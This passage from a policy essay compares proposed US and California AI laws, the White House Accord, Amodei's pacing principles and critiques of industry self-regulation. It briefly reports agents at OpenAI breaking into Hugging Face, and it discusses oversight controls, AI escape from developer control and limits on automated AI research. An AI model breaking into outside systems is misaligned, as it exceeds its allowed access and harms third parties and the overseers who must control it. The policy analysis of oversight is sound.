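Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before every release of an advanced model. Independent organisations would do the testing, as under FRONTIER. Licensing puts the burden of proof on the developer, but it doesn't settle what the developer has to prove. One official could approve a model because nobody had found a serious danger, while another applying the same law could reject it because nobody had ruled one out.

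The SAFE AI Act goes furthest. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before internal use and before release, which would cover the period when the agents at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and developers would be liable if their models took unintended actions that harmed third parties. The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs also says the bill would impose civil penalties and set minimum requirements that states could add to.

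It is also the first of these bills to directly address the speed of development. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests AI models, could hold companies to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on what goes into building a model, such as computing power. It could also require a specified level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

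A limit of this kind would be a hard constraint for a company, but the agency might choose it by weighing costs and benefits. Unless Congress told the agency to ignore cost, as the Clean Air Act does for air quality limits, the White House would normally expect a cost-benefit analysis of an expensive rule. Doing the balancing when the limit is set would be sensible, because officials would debate the tradeoff once, in public, and a company with a finished model couldn't reopen the debate by citing diseases the model might cure.

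The drawback is that most of the draft's measures would take effect after 18 months, as long as an entire full-speed takeoff in the AI Futures Project's example, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately. Only one Republican, Celeste Maloy, backs the draft. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026), but President Trump has dismissed calls for regulation and could veto a bill.

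California may act sooner. On 7 December, State Senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act. According to *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the bill would cap the share of computing power that companies devote to AI research, set minimum spending on safety and security, and make companies wait before using a new model for AI research. It could also lead to limits on how fast or how far capabilities grow, which the government would adjust over time. Mowshowitz endorses the bill because of the urgency, but would not have endorsed a similar one a year ago for fear that officials would implement it badly or too aggressively. If passed in this form, the bill would set the kind of substantive limit that SB 53 lacks.

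### The White House Accord

The Trump administration prefers to let companies regulate themselves. On 29 September 2026, the president and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists its four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment, and keep it from hacking other systems
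- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

These layers could catch a good deal of carelessness, and banks and accounting firms use similar ones. But the Accord creates no legal duties. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Trump called it "morally binding", while Amodei, who signed it, told reporters it was only "a start".

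In early December the signatories accepted deadlines. By 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to hold a board committee meeting. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The companies have also not fully settled which "key areas" the controls will monitor, according to IT之家's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026), a Chinese report based on American coverage. Until they do, an auditor can confirm that a company has controls but will struggle to judge whether they are the right ones.

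### Amodei's five principles

On 30 November Amodei went further than the Accord in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which proposes legislation based on five principles. Developers would have to assess the risks of their models, have the models tested and audited, and admit "embedded evaluators", outside experts who work at a company with an employee's access. Speed limits would stop AI research from reaching full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves without human guidance. The fifth principle is to pace the frontier, which means slowing the growth of capabilities enough for safety work to keep up.

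Amodei rejects a halt to AI development as infeasible and undesirable, and writes that people can never reduce the risks to zero but can make them "very small". A British inspector would find this attitude familiar but would ask him to specify how small the risks should be.

Anthropic has begun to apply some of the principles to itself. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company put off training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. After training a model that advances the frontier, it will also wait 14 days before using the model in research to make later models more capable. Amodei calls the waiting period experimental and a small first step towards a speed limit.

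One advantage of a fixed wait is that it slows fast progress more than slow progress. If each such model depended entirely on help from the previous one, a 14-day wait would lengthen a company's yearly training cycle by about 4% and a monthly cycle by nearly half. But the company decides which models "advance the frontier", and nothing prevents it from dropping the rule when a competitor catches up.

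### Numbers that limit the government

Companies' proposals tend to define procedures more precisely than limits. OpenAI's perplexity proposal has no agreed threshold, and neither do Amodei's speed limits. The Institute for Security and Technology found similar gaps in OpenAI's June blueprint for federal regulation. The blueprint would hold developers liable for severe harms, but it states this only as a principle, without a workable legal standard. Its safety checks would also depend on CAISI having enough staff and equipment to keep up with every frontier release.

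Some vagueness is defensible, because nobody yet knows how to measure the risk of losing control of a model, and a bad number in a statute could last for years. But a company that asks for a fixed limit could at least say what should be measured and propose a first figure for others to criticize.

In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had circulated in Congress. Under the bill's main test, as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or an escape from its developer's control.

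These numbers restrict the government. HSE's rule for industrial disasters also starts at about 50 deaths, but it adds a probability, 1 in 5,000 a year, above which the risk is intolerable. The draft sets no probability and requires the danger to be imminent. An official who thought a model had a 1 in 100 chance of causing a catastrophe within five years might have no power to stop it. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that the draft is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and could make a dangerous release harder to prevent than it is now. Anthropic replied that the draft contained the policies it had advocated since June.

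The draft would also have overridden some state laws. Six weeks later, Amodei made a substantial concession, writing that a federal law should be mainly a floor and that states should be free to go further in most areas. This hasn't yet won over many people outside Anthropic. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes the reception of his proposals there as chilly.

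### Should companies set their own pace?

The political commentator Dave Karpf thinks Amodei is the wrong person to design these rules. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a September response to Amodei's first essay on pacing, Karpf (2026) accepts that Amodei's concern is sincere. But he argues that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, which was ahead in the race and preparing to sell shares, and that the company can revise them whenever they get in its way. Anthropic's decision in February to drop its commitment to stop training if it lacked adequate safeguards supports the second point.

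Karpf's claim that Amodei wants the industry to regulate itself is less fair. The September essay called on governments to require embedded evaluators at other companies, and the November one asked for legislation on all five principles. A six-week delay also hurts a company whose rivals are seldom more than a few months behind. Still, Karpf's warning applies to legislation too if the companies write it, since a rule that makes everyone do what Anthropic already does puts very little burden on Anthropic.

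Karpf is most convincing about the evaluators. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf replies that those supervisors are effective because the government requires them and can impose large fines. A company that invites an evaluator in can also ask it to leave. Money is also a problem. Karpf has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. Evaluators who earn a fifth of that will be tempted to apply, and those who earn as much will probably depend on the industry for their pay. Karpf compares them to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited the energy company Enron before Enron collapsed in 2001. Anthropic's October draft would let developers pay their evaluators, provided the payment didn't depend on the results.

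The evaluators in the SAFE AI Act would work for the government, so a company couldn't dismiss them or stop their pay. They could still leave for a job at the company they were inspecting. Congress could reduce that temptation by paying them far more than ordinary civil servants and making them wait before joining a developer. The government would not need many evaluators. The Institute for Security and Technology counts roughly five frontier developers, and suggests that with so few, government assessments could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors.
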